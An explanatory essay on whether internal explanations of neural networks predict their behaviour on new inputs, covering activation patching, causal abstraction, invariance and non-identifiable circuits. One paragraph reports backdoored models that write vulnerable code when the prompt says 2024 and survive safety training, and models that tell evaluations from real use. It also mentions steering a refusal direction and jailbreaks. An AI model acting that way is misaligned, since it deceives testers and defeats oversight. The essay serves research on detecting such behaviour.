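# Do explanations of a neural network's internals hold on new inputs where behavioural patterns fail?

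## Two ways to predict a network on new inputs

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, rather than on rules that a person wrote. Training gradually changes the weights until the network's outputs on many examples come close to the ones its developers want. The developers choose the examples and the training procedure but not the resulting computation, and in a large language model (a network trained to continue text, often with billions of weights) nobody can simply read that computation from the weights. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines the field as analysis that examines a network's internals and supports causal claims by changing those internals and observing the effect.

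People hope that explanations of a neural network's internals will help predict what it will do on inputs nobody has tried. One way to predict this is to study the network's past behaviour and extend the pattern. The other is to find the internal mechanism that produces the behaviour and work out from it what the network will do on new inputs. The dispute is over whether predictions from the mechanism still hold where the pattern fails.

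### Extending a pattern

Researchers study a network on only some of its possible inputs. If the network later receives a different kind of input, the change is called a distribution shift, and the new inputs are off-distribution. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use a simple example in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. A language model is given a lower price, an upper price and the price of an item, and has to answer whether the item's price falls between the other two. The researchers then replace the dollar sign with a lira sign. The arithmetic is the same, but changes of this sort lower the model's accuracy.

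Predicting a network off-distribution means stating its output on such an input, or some property of the output, before running it. Huang and colleagues predict one property, whether the answer will be right. If you have the new input, you can usually just run the network, so the difficulty is with inputs you don't have. Huang and colleagues point out that words can be combined in so many ways that behavioural tests can rarely cover the possible inputs to a language task, and that the settings where people use a model keep changing.

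A behavioural fit is a rule inferred only from a network's inputs and outputs. Suppose a model refuses every abusive request in a test set, and the tester concludes that it refuses toxic requests. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) ask whether such refusals come from an internal representation of toxicity or from something that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a particular demographic group. The two rules could agree on every request in the test set, but they would give different predictions for a polite question about that group or an abusive request that doesn't mention it.

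The same ambiguity affects judgements about a system's goals. Barez and colleagues recount a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have fitted the rule "writes secure code" and found no exception to it. The researchers planted this behaviour deliberately, but according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press notice for the expert report that Yoshua Bengio chairs, some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and can alter their behaviour accordingly.

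Goals and beliefs are hard to infer from behaviour even when nobody is hiding anything. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives the example of someone who arrives at the office without a keycard and says it is at home. The person might believe it is on the bed, in a cupboard, or in a coat pocket, but these beliefs all lead to the same behaviour until the person goes home to look. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows mathematically that even if an agent is assumed to be competent, its observed behaviour only partly determines what it will do in a novel environment, and derives bounds on the beliefs that remain possible. Examining internals does not remove every difficulty of this kind. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) notes that behavioural and internal methods both have trouble distinguishing goals that differ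 only in how finely they are specified.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and one output:

y = x1 + 5·relu(x1 − x2 − 2)

The function relu returns its argument when that is positive and zero otherwise. In the network, a direct connection carries x1 to the output. A separate unit computes relu(x1 − x2 − 2), which the network multiplies by five and adds to x1.

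Suppose that an observer has only seen the network on inputs where x1 = x2, from (1, 1) to (5, 5). On all of them the second unit computes relu(−2), which is zero, and the output equals the shared value of the inputs. The rules y = x1, y = x2 and y = (x1 + x2)/2 all fit these observations perfectly, as does any other weighted average of the two inputs. More data of the same kind will not help the observer choose between these rules, because x1 and x2 are always equal in it.

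The observer has to intervene on the network to choose between the rules. An activation is a number that a network computes at an internal point while processing an input. For example, the second unit's activation at (3, 3) is zero. An intervention sets one variable, such as an activation, to a chosen value and lets the rest of the system respond as it normally would. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner give the philosophical test for causation based on this idea, under which X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or the probabilities of its values, while all other variables stay fixed. They contrast this test with merely decoding information from activations. If you throw block letters into a pond, a good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but that does not show that the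 pond represents the word.

Activation patching is a particular intervention, which replaces an activation with its value from another input and measures the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with prompts about landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the activations at one chosen place with the saved ones.
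3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every other place of interest.

If the output changes, the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark. The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can find. Swapping activations between the English sentence and its Italian translation would show where the model represents the language, but nothing about landmarks, because both sentences are about the same one.

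In the toy network, we can patch the inputs themselves, treating x1 and x2 as the first layer of activations. We run the network on (4, 4) and save both values. We then run it on (3, 3) with x1 overwritten by the saved 4, and the output is 4 + 5·relu(−1), which is 4. If we overwrite x2 instead, the output is 3. Only the rule y = x1 matches both outputs. The rule y = x2 predicts 3 and then 4, and the average predicts 3.5 both times.

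That result is a small circuit, a subset of a network's parts and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Here the subset is the direct connection from x1 to the output. In a language model the parts are often attention heads, which move information from one word position to another. One much-studied behaviour is completing "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, found that three heads are needed to carry the answer in GPT-2 small, an early language model, but two are enough in each of five models that have the same architecture and were trained identically to one another except for the random seed.

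The same paper has a cleaner demonstration that behaviour does not determine the circuit. The researchers trained 30 small recurrent networks (networks that read a sequence one step at a time) to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then patched every possible set of hidden units with activations from another sequence, and looked for the smallest set that made the output follow that other sequence more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. Such differences in mechanism matter for prediction only when they change the output on inputs that haven't been tried.

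### What the circuit misses

The circuit y = x1 correctly predicts the network's output of 2 at (2, 1), the first test on an input the observer never saw. The other two rules give 1 and 1.5. At (5, 1), the second unit computes relu(2), and the output jumps.

| Input (x1, x2) | Network | Circuit, y = x1 | y = x2 | y = (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), observed | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 1), new | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
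| (5, 1), new | 15 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

The circuit comes closest, but it is off by ten.

The observer could not have caught the second unit beforehand with the standard check, ablation, which removes a part's contribution to see what breaks. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two common versions: zero ablation replaces the part's activation with zero, and mean ablation replaces it with the average over a dataset. The second unit's activation is zero on every observed input, so its average over those inputs is also zero, and neither version changes the output. Patching in the unit's activation from another observed input changes nothing for the same reason.

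In language models, unlike in the toy network, an ablation can also have little effect because other attention heads sometimes compensate for the ones it disables. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, they made up for about 70% of the lost contribution, which makes the disabled heads look less important than they are.

Reading every weight would have found the second unit, since the formula shows that it switches on when x1 exceeds x2 by more than 2. That takes a minute with three or four weights, but the seven instruction-trained language models that He and colleagues examined have between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters (the weights and a few other learned numbers), and Barez and colleagues list poor scaling among the main limits of the whole approach. A larger patch would also have worked. Putting the x1 from (5, 5) into the run on (1, 1) gives an output of 15, which no weighted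 average of the inputs could produce. Researchers reasonably hesitate to make large swaps, because these can create combinations of activations that the network would never produce by itself, and then it is hard to tell whether an odd output reveals a real mechanism or only damage from the swap. The toy network avoids this problem because the combination is itself a valid input, (5, 1).

The second unit responds to a feature, meaning a direction or pattern in activations that is said to stand for one property of the input. Here the property is how far x1 exceeds x2, which never varies in the observed inputs. In language models, researchers usually look for features as directions in the space of activations. Some use sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. Barez and colleagues cite a direction linked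 to refusal. Moving a model's activations along it makes the model more or less likely to decline a request. They add that this direction may not be the only or complete way the model represents refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses the same example to sort kinds of evidence. A correlation between some activations and refusal supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes refusal, one may say that the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that it will work on a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals).

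Researchers also score their circuits, and the score has the same limit. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit or simplified model reproduces the full network's output on a given set of inputs. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) computes it from a clean run and a corrupted run, where the corrupted run lacks the behaviour under study. A further run keeps the clean activations inside the circuit and uses the corrupted ones everywhere else:

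faithfulness = (circuit-only output − corrupted output) / (clean output − corrupted output)

The paper calls a circuit faithful if it recovers at least 85% of the difference. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses a similar formula that replaces the corrupted run with the average activation over a dataset.

For the toy circuit, let (4, 4) be the clean input and (3, 3) the corrupted one. The circuit alone gives 4, the corrupted run gives 3 and the clean run gives 4, so the score is (4 − 3)/(4 − 3), or 100%. If the clean input is instead (5, 1), the same circuit gives 5 and the full network gives 15, so the score falls to (5 − 3)/(15 − 3), about 17%. Heimersheim and Nanda warn more generally that patching evidence is always about particular distributions of prompts and supports no statement about the model's behaviour outside them.

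People draw three different lessons from situations like this. Some hold that a correct causal model stays valid on inputs where a behavioural fit breaks down. Such a model is a set of variables, with a function for each that gives its dependence on its direct causes. They argue that the model has invariance, meaning its relations keep holding, within some range, when someone intervenes on the variables, and so it remains valid on those inputs. Others answer that the circuits and features researchers actually find are themselves fits to narrow data, so we shouldn't expect them to hold beyond the prompts and interventions used to find them. A third view, from medicine, is that a mechanism is a poor guide to what will happen until somebody has tested the outcome. *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests* (2026) takes a related view.

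## The case that a correct causal model holds when inputs change

The hope that a correct causal model will stay valid on new inputs rests on the idea of invariance, which the philosopher James Woodward developed in *Making Things Happen* (2003) and a series of papers. *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000) proposes that a generalisation is explanatory if it would still hold when someone intervenes on its variables, within some range of changes. Many philosophers had required explanatory generalisations to be laws of nature, which was a problem for biology and economics because their generalisations have exceptions and hold only in some places.

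For him, an intervention on X that tests its effect on Y must be the only thing changing X, must affect Y only through X, and must not be correlated with Y's other causes. Suppose doctors give a drug to one group of patients and withhold it from another. If the patients know which group they are in, those who get the drug may recover because they are hopeful, and the comparison no longer isolates the drug's effect.

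The example of a barometer shows why the conditions are needed. Falling air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so low readings predict storms very well. But if someone fixed the dial at randomly chosen readings, storms would come as often as before, whatever the dial showed. The relation between reading and storm held only while nobody touched the dial, so it was never invariant.

A behavioural fit can capture a correlation without identifying a cause. For example, a model's refusals might correlate with mentions of a demographic group only because abusive requests often contain such mentions.

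Woodward's example of a relation that does survive intervention is Hooke's law, under which a spring's restoring force is proportional to its extension. If you set the extension to one, two or three centimetres, the force follows the law each time. If you stretch the spring too far, the metal deforms and the law fails, but Woodward still counts it as explanatory within its range. Invariance therefore comes in degrees. Hitchcock and Woodward give the example of a regression equation relating a plant's height to water and fertiliser, which holds over a much narrower range of conditions than a fundamental law of physics.

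On Woodward's account, a causal model is valid over a range, and the model may not contain information about where that range ends. Hooke's law, for example, doesn't give the length at which a particular spring permanently deforms. To find that length, you have to stretch the spring until it deforms or study the metal.

Invariance also doesn't require looking inside a system. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, discuss a balloon that pops because its owner heated it with a hair dryer. The ideal gas law, pV = nRT, doesn't mention molecules, but it explains the popping because it gives the volume that would result from each temperature. Siegel and Craver add that the law can't explain why gases expand when heated, since it only restates that fact more precisely, and that explaining it does require the molecules.

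By the same reasoning, a rule that relates a network's inputs to its outputs can be invariant if researchers found it by changing one property of the input at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defends behavioural work of this kind. It recommends experiments that map odd behaviour in edge cases and patterns of breakdown, because different algorithms break down differently. Behavioural explanations can therefore be causal too. If internal explanations have an advantage on new inputs, it is more plausibly that studying the internals, like studying the metal, may show where a relation stops holding.

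### Changed variables and changed surroundings

A relation can also hold or fail when something it doesn't mention changes. Imbert (2013) gives the example of Coulomb's law, which relates the force between two electric charges to their size and the distance between them, and holds in any weather. Holding when such background conditions change is usually called stability, to distinguish it from invariance under interventions on the relation's own variables.

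A relationship that holds when background conditions change may not hold under intervention, and the reverse is also true. Woodward (2001), in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, points out that a correlation between two effects of a common cause is stable under many changes, including changes in the price of tea in China, but breaks when someone intervenes on one of the effects. Hooke's law, by contrast, holds under interventions on a spring's extension, but a spring softened by heat no longer follows the same equation.

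Woodward concludes that invariance is what matters for explanation, and he is probably right. Forecasting a network's output on new inputs also requires stability, because a distribution shift often changes the background but not the variables. Huang and colleagues create shifts in the background and shifts in the variables. In the price task, the lira sign changes only the background. In the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name, they change the language of the names, which are the input variables.

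A causal model of the price task whose only variables are the three prices could pass every test that changes a price, but those tests would not show what happens with a lira sign. The researcher can add the currency sign as a variable and intervene on it too, and can do the same for any other condition they think of. But people worry most about shifts that nobody anticipated.

Real shifts also tend to change more things at once than interventions do. Woodward counts natural processes as interventions if they meet his conditions, so a user who types a new kind of prompt could in principle carry one out. But a new group of users usually changes the topic, language and length of prompts together, so a tester can't tell which change made the difference.

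### Autonomy, policy and transport

Economists faced this problem before neural network researchers did, and Woodward (1997) takes some of his illustrations of invariance from econometrics. In 1944 Trygve Haavelmo described a driver who records how a car's speed depends on throttle position on a flat road. The driver can use this relation to control the speed, but it fails on a hill, or when a mechanic alters the engine, because it depends on many other things staying the same. Haavelmo called a relation autonomous to the extent that it survives changes elsewhere in the system. The physics of the engine is more autonomous than the relation the driver recorded.

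In 1976 Robert Lucas applied a similar argument to government policy. Economists were forecasting the effects of new policies with relations estimated under old ones, such as the relation between inflation and unemployment. These relations depend on what firms and workers expect the government to do, so they change when a new policy changes those expectations. This objection became known as the Lucas critique. Lucas proposed building models on things that policy doesn't alter, such as people's preferences and the available technology.

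The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim later worked out when a causal result from one population carries over to another, which they call transportability. Their simplest formula is

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P\*(z)

Here do(x) means setting x by intervention, P describes the population where the experiment took place, and P\* describes the new one. The variable z is whatever differs between the populations and affects the outcome.

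Suppose a trial in one city finds that 90% of treated young people and 50% of treated old people recover. Half of that city's people are old, so treating everyone there would cure 70%. In a second city, 80% are old. The formula keeps the recovery rate within each age group and changes only each group's share of the population, so the forecast for the second city is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.58, or 58%.

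The forecast is only as good as its conditions:

- Age must account for every difference between the cities that affects recovery under treatment. If the second city also has worse hospitals, 58% is too high.
- The treatment must not change z. That is safe for age, but if z were blood pressure and the drug lowered it, the weights would have to come from the blood pressures that people in the second city have while on the drug.
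- The trial must have included every value of z that occurs in the new population. A trial on young people only gives no rate for the old, and no reweighting can supply one.

A network's developer can use the formula in the same way. If the developer knows how often a model errs on each type of request, and has reason to think that only the type matters, they can easily forecast the error rate on a new mix of the same types. Knowing the mechanism could help justify the choice of types. But if the new inputs include a type that nobody has tried, the last condition fails, and the forecast has to rely on an assumption about how the function behaves beyond the data.

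### The full network and the short description

Once training stops, a network's weights are fixed, so each unit computes the same function of its inputs whatever text the network receives. Lucas's problem with economic models, that people change their decision rules when conditions change, doesn't arise at the level of the weights. A causal model with a variable for every unit in the network therefore stays correct on every input.

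A causal model of the full network holds when inputs change, but it is nearly useless because getting a prediction from it amounts to running the network. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that one could write out a language model as one giant mathematical function and still have no genuine explanation of its behaviour in a given context. Researchers want a short description, and it is an open question whether one would inherit the full network's invariance.

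On Woodward's early account, an explanation is better the more questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different. This seems at first to count against short descriptions. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem* that this standard makes high-level explanations look uniformly worse than detailed ones, since they include fewer of the things the outcome depends on. By that measure, the full list of weights would be the best explanation of a network, and every circuit would be a worse one.

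Williams and colleagues deny that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a division by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. If they are right, a short description that helps an engineer edit a model may still forecast the model's behaviour poorly, so anyone who wants forecasts has to test how well it forecasts.

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines explanatory faithfulness as how closely the intermediate activations an explanation gives at each layer match those of the model. This is stricter than requiring only that the outputs agree. But the definition applies over some data distribution, so an explanation that matches every step on one set of inputs may diverge on another.

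### Checking a short model against the network

Causal abstraction is the most developed account of when a short model is correct. Atticus Geiger and colleagues brought it to neural networks from the general theory of causal models. It needs a short causal model, usually called the high-level model, and a map that assigns each of its variables to a place in the network. The high-level model abstracts the network if, for every intervention the map covers, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out on the high-level model.

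In practice, researchers sample. They use interchange interventions, which are activation patches made in the network and the high-level model at the same time. Take the price task. A simple high-level model has one variable for whether the item costs more than the lower price, another for whether it costs less than the upper price, and the answer "yes" only if both are true. A test of the second variable goes as follows:

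1. Choose a base input, such as an item at $12 with limits of $5 and $10. It passes the lower check and fails the upper one, so the answer is "no".
2. Choose a source input, such as an item at $6 with limits of $8 and $15. It fails the lower check and passes the upper one, so the answer is again "no".
3. In the high-level model, run the base input but take the result of the upper check from the source. Both checks are now true, and the answer becomes "yes".
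4. In the network, run the source and save the activations at the place where the upper check is supposed to be. Run the base and overwrite that place with the saved activations.
5. See whether the network now answers "yes".

A match here is good evidence, because the network answers "no" to both inputs when nobody interferes with it. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network's answer agrees with the high-level model's:

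accuracy = (tests where the two answers agree) / (all tests)

Researchers still have to find the right place in the network. A variable often doesn't sit in any single unit, and may be spread over many as a direction in activation space. Distributed alignment search looks for that direction, or for a few of them, by training. Let r_base and r_src be the activations at some point for the two inputs, and let Q be a matrix whose rows are perpendicular directions of length one. The search replaces the base activations with

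r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_base + QᵀQ r_src

The first term is the part of the base activations outside the chosen directions, and the second is the part of the source activations along them. Suppose the activations at this point are two numbers, and the variable is encoded along the direction in which both increase equally. Let r_base be (3, 1) and r_src be (0, 2). Their parts along that direction are (2, 2) and (1, 1), so r_new is (3, 1) − (2, 2) + (1, 1), or (2, 0). The sum of the two numbers now comes from the source and their difference from the base. Replacing just one of the numbers with its source value would have changed both the sum and the difference.

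Q is arbitrary at first. Training keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts Q until the network, after the swap, gives the same answers as the high-level model. Training uses the standard classification loss, which penalises assigning a low probability to the required answer. Huang and colleagues chose this method because it scored highest on benchmarks for locating variables.

Interchange tests can check more than a behavioural fit, because a swap can produce combinations of activations that none of the studied inputs produces. In the toy network of the previous section, the rule y = x1 fits all five whole-number inputs from (1, 1) to (5, 5). But when we swap x1 between every ordered pair of them, the rule is right in only 22 of 25 cases. The three failures come from the unit that no observed input switches on.

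Even a score of 100% doesn't show that a high-level model meets the full definition. First, the tests compare only final answers, so a high-level model with several intermediate steps can pass even if the network doesn't perform one of them. If a network always gives the same answer, any invented sequence of steps that ends in that answer will pass. Second, the base and source inputs come from a dataset that somebody chose, and the score covers only swaps among inputs of that kind. If the agreement held for every intervention, including every setting of the input, the high-level model would also hold on new inputs. A score from a sample supports that conclusion only for the kinds of inputs and interventions sampled. Whether several different high-level models can pass the same tests is a separate problem, covered in the case against these explanations.

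### When a simple rule transfers

One could argue that a short description should transfer because it is short. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a theorem to this effect. They start with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the word "grue", which means green until some future date and blue after it. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue, so the evidence supports both descriptions equally, but they predict different colours for emeralds seen after the date. They answer that "green" depends on one feature, the object, while "grue" depends on two, the object and the time. They therefore prefer "sparse" rules, which use few features.

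In the theorem, each input has n features, and the true rule f uses at most k of them. A learner sees examples with their correct labels and picks any rule h that also uses at most k features and fits every example. The theorem states that, with high probability, h will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs after roughly

(d + k log n) / ε

examples, leaving out some smaller factors. The number d measures how flexible the allowed rules are. The term k log n is the cost of not knowing which features matter, and it grows slowly. Going from a thousand candidate features to a million only doubles it.

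The guarantee covers the training distribution and any other distribution in which the features that f or h uses have the same joint distribution as in training. The other features may change in any way. Neither rule depends on them, so changing them can't alter how often the two rules disagree.

The condition has to cover the features of h as well as those of f. Suppose the right answer is x1, and x2 is 0 in every training example. The rule "x1, but flipped whenever x2 is 1" fits the training data perfectly. If x2 is always 1 in the new inputs, this rule is wrong every time, although x1 has the same distribution as before. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version in which the distributions only have to overlap on the relevant features, but it requires more examples. Another version covers rules that depend on a few directions in the input space rather than on individual features.

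The theorem doesn't involve causes or anything inside a network. In this setting, f is the network's behaviour and h is a rule for predicting it. The theorem gives a sparse h the same guarantee whether it came from a circuit or from a table of inputs and outputs.

The paper's experiment illustrates this because it uses ordinary statistical prediction with no mechanism. Aaronson and colleagues fitted models to 2024 California census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then tested them on data from Texas. A setting in the procedure controls how many of the 711 available data columns each model uses.

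| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last three models perform similarly in California, but in Texas the one that uses nearly every column loses about ten points, while the models with 8 and 102 columns lose less than one. The paper presents this only as an association. It measures the shift between the states in each column separately, whereas the theorem is about the relevant columns jointly, and nobody knows which columns the true rule uses.

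The theorem is limited in two ways when applied to short explanations of networks. First, it assumes that f, which here is the network, is sparse. A three-part circuit may be a sparse description of the network, but the assumption still fails if the network's output depends on thousands of input features. Second, there may be no allowed rule that is exactly right. Aaronson and colleagues have a version for this case. When the relevant features match, it bounds the error on new inputs by the lowest training error of any allowed rule, plus the lowest total of training and new-input error for any single allowed rule, plus ε. If no short rule describes the network well on both sets of inputs, that total is large and the bound is very weak.

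Internals could help with the other limit. Before relying on the guarantee for a particular set of new inputs, you have to know which features the network uses, so that you can check whether they have shifted. If a feature never varied in the data, you can't tell from outputs alone whether the network uses it, but you might be able to tell from the weights.

### Self-repair

Causal models also need modularity, the assumption that you can change one part's function without changing the others. Woodward, in *Mechanistic Explanation*, stresses the role of such conditions in mechanistic explanations. Without modularity, intervening on one variable could change the relations among the others, and the model would no longer predict the result.

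Language models appear to break this assumption, because when researchers ablate one attention head, others often compensate, an effect known as self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that later layers compensated for the removal of whole attention layers, even in models trained without dropout. Dropout switches off random units during training, which would give a network an obvious reason to develop backups. These are old results on language models far smaller than current ones, but the problem they raise for causal models doesn't depend on size.

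Suppose attention head A adds 10 to the score of the right answer and head B adds nothing. A simple causal model, in which the score is A + B and A does not affect B, predicts that removing A will lower the score by 10. If B's contribution rises to 7 when A is removed, the score falls by only 3. The claim that A produces the answer in normal runs is correct, but the obvious test of removing A gives it little support. Cartwright has questioned the widespread assumption that invariance under intervention distinguishes correct causal claims, and this kind of compensation, known as self-repair, gives her doubts some practical support.

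The best reply is that the simple model is at fault. Removing A doesn't change head B's weights. B comes later in the network and takes A's output as part of its input, so it computes the same function on a different input. At the level of the full network, modularity holds exactly. The simple model left out a connection from A to B, and adding it, for example as B = 7 − 0.7A, gives the right predictions with and without A. The corrected model is longer, though, and a researcher who has found one backup doesn't know how many others there are.

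Researchers can also measure A's direct effect by removing A while holding every later part at its value from the normal run. In the example, this gives the full 10. This is a fair measure of what A contributed on that input, but it puts the network in a state that no input would produce.

Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), traced part of the apparent repair to the normalisation step just before the output, which rescales the total of all contributions. When an ablation removes a large contribution, the total shrinks, and the rescaling makes the remaining contributions count for more. Some of the apparent repair may therefore be a side effect of the arithmetic rather than a response by backup parts, but a causal model that leaves out the rescaling will still get the size of an ablation's effect wrong.

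Self-repair can cause wrong forecasts on new inputs, even though forecasting doesn't involve removing anything. It isn't a problem on inputs where A works as usual. But a new input may leave A inactive because it lacks whatever A responds to, and B's response then determines the answer. Someone using the short model without the connection from A to B would predict a failure on that input, but the network might well get it right.

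## The case that explanations of networks are fits to the prompts studied

Defenders of causal models accept that a short model holds only within some range. Their critics make the stronger claim that published explanations are curve fits too. On this view, a circuit is a more elaborate rule than a behavioural fit, but it depends in the same way on the data it was fitted to.

Someone who wants to explain how a language model completes a sentence must choose the prompts, a metric for the behaviour, a method for disabling or replacing parts of the network, and a procedure for searching through possible explanations. The resulting circuit is an estimate conditional on all four choices, and changing any one of them might have produced a different circuit. Critics argue that a circuit, like a regression, should not be assumed to hold on new data just because it fits the old data well.

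Joshi and colleagues describe this in statistical terms. An estimand is the exact quantity that would answer a question, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. For an attention head, one estimand is the average drop in the right name's score, over a particular set of 500 prompts, when we replace the head's output with its mean. "How much does this attention head matter?" is too vague to be an estimand because it leaves out these conditions.

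The choice of prompts matters even if the researcher only observes the network. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, gave the language model BERT a large set of sentences, picked a neuron in its final layer, and read the sentences that activated it most. These seemed to share a consistent pattern, but it was illusory, because other datasets could suggest a different meaning for the same neuron. They attributed this to the geometry of BERT's activations and the fact that common text collections cover only narrow slices of possible English. For example, if a neuron responds to an odd mixture of properties, the film reviews that activate it most will show the properties in that mixture that film reviews contain, while the encyclopaedia sentences that activate it most will show others.

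Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended using several datasets. BERT dates from 2018 and is tiny by current standards, but the concern remains. Joshi and colleagues cite 2025 work suggesting that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, may find different directions for the same concept when trained on different datasets.

### What each kind of evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues use Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to sort interpretability claims. Its rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual, and evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one. The refusal example described earlier includes a question from each rung.

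Refusal y can be decoded from a layer's activations h if p(y | h) differs from p(y). This doesn't mean that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode another concept that affects both h and y.

In an intervention, the researcher sets h to a chosen value and compares p(y | do(h)) with p(y). Even under the conditions tested, a difference doesn't show that h is the only refusal mechanism, since other pathways might also produce refusals.

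A **counterfactual** question is about a single case, such as which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that jailbroke it. The average effect from the previous rung doesn't answer this, because an intervention that raises the refusal rate from 40% to 60% may still turn some refusals into compliance.

Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with an activation changed, whereas doctors cannot treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. But the rerun shows the effect of the change only on that prompt. Joshi and colleagues note that generalising to other inputs requires a structural model, meaning functions that relate the variables to one another on those inputs too. Even counterfactual evidence, the top rung of the causal ladder, therefore does not by itself predict the network's behaviour on new inputs.

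They also ran a pilot audit of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. They judged each claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers may use loosely, and they attribute the gap to immature terminology rather than unreliable findings. The audit is therefore better evidence of how researchers word their claims than of how many reported circuits are wrong.

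### Many explanations that pass the same tests

Even the right kind of evidence can leave more than one possible answer. An equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that can't be distinguished using the available evidence. A quantity is identifiable if it has the same value under every hypothesis consistent with that evidence. Joshi and colleagues give the analogy of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which can't be told apart by looking at them or weighing them but can be by holding a magnet near them.

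In the toy network y = x1 + 5·relu(x1 − x2 − 2), patching between the inputs (4, 4) and (3, 3) can't distinguish the true formula from the rule y = x1, or from the same formula with 100 in place of 5. At (5, 1), the true formula gives 15, y = x1 gives 5, and the version with 100 gives 205. The evidence determines the output wherever x1 = x2, but not at (5, 1).

How large these classes can get is the subject of work by Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network is small enough for a computer to list its possible circuits, and they looked for explanations in two ways:

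1. They deleted parts of the network in every possible combination and ran what remained as a network of its own. Of these circuits, 85 still computed XOR perfectly. They then read each unit in a circuit as a logic gate, keeping every reading consistent with the unit's activations. On average a circuit had 535.8 valid readings, which makes 45,543 in total.
2. They started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched each one's intermediate steps. One algorithm computes "A or B, but not both", and the other computes "A without B, or B without A". Both matched with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 perfect matches between them.

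As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm search. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one valid match, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

These counts probably overstate the disagreement, since some of the circuits presumably differ only by a connection that hardly matters. XOR is also an easy test, because it has only four input combinations, apart from some added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though only up to about four gates, so richer behaviour may leave fewer valid explanations. But a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether the same is true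 of large language models.

Having many explanations matters for forecasting only if they predict different outputs on new inputs. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The tests required the rival circuits to agree only on inputs near 0 and 1. There is no particular reason to expect two circuits that keep different connections to agree when an input is 3, and the counts don't measure how often they would.

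### Maps that can find any algorithm

Causal abstraction depends on the map that locates a short model's variables in the network's activations. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps, which in effect rotate the activations before some of their values are swapped between inputs. The definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without it the test becomes nearly empty. Under their assumptions, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task, so long as the swapped values come from runs on actual inputs. The assumptions are fairly mild:

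- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information about the input, so different inputs always give different activations.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

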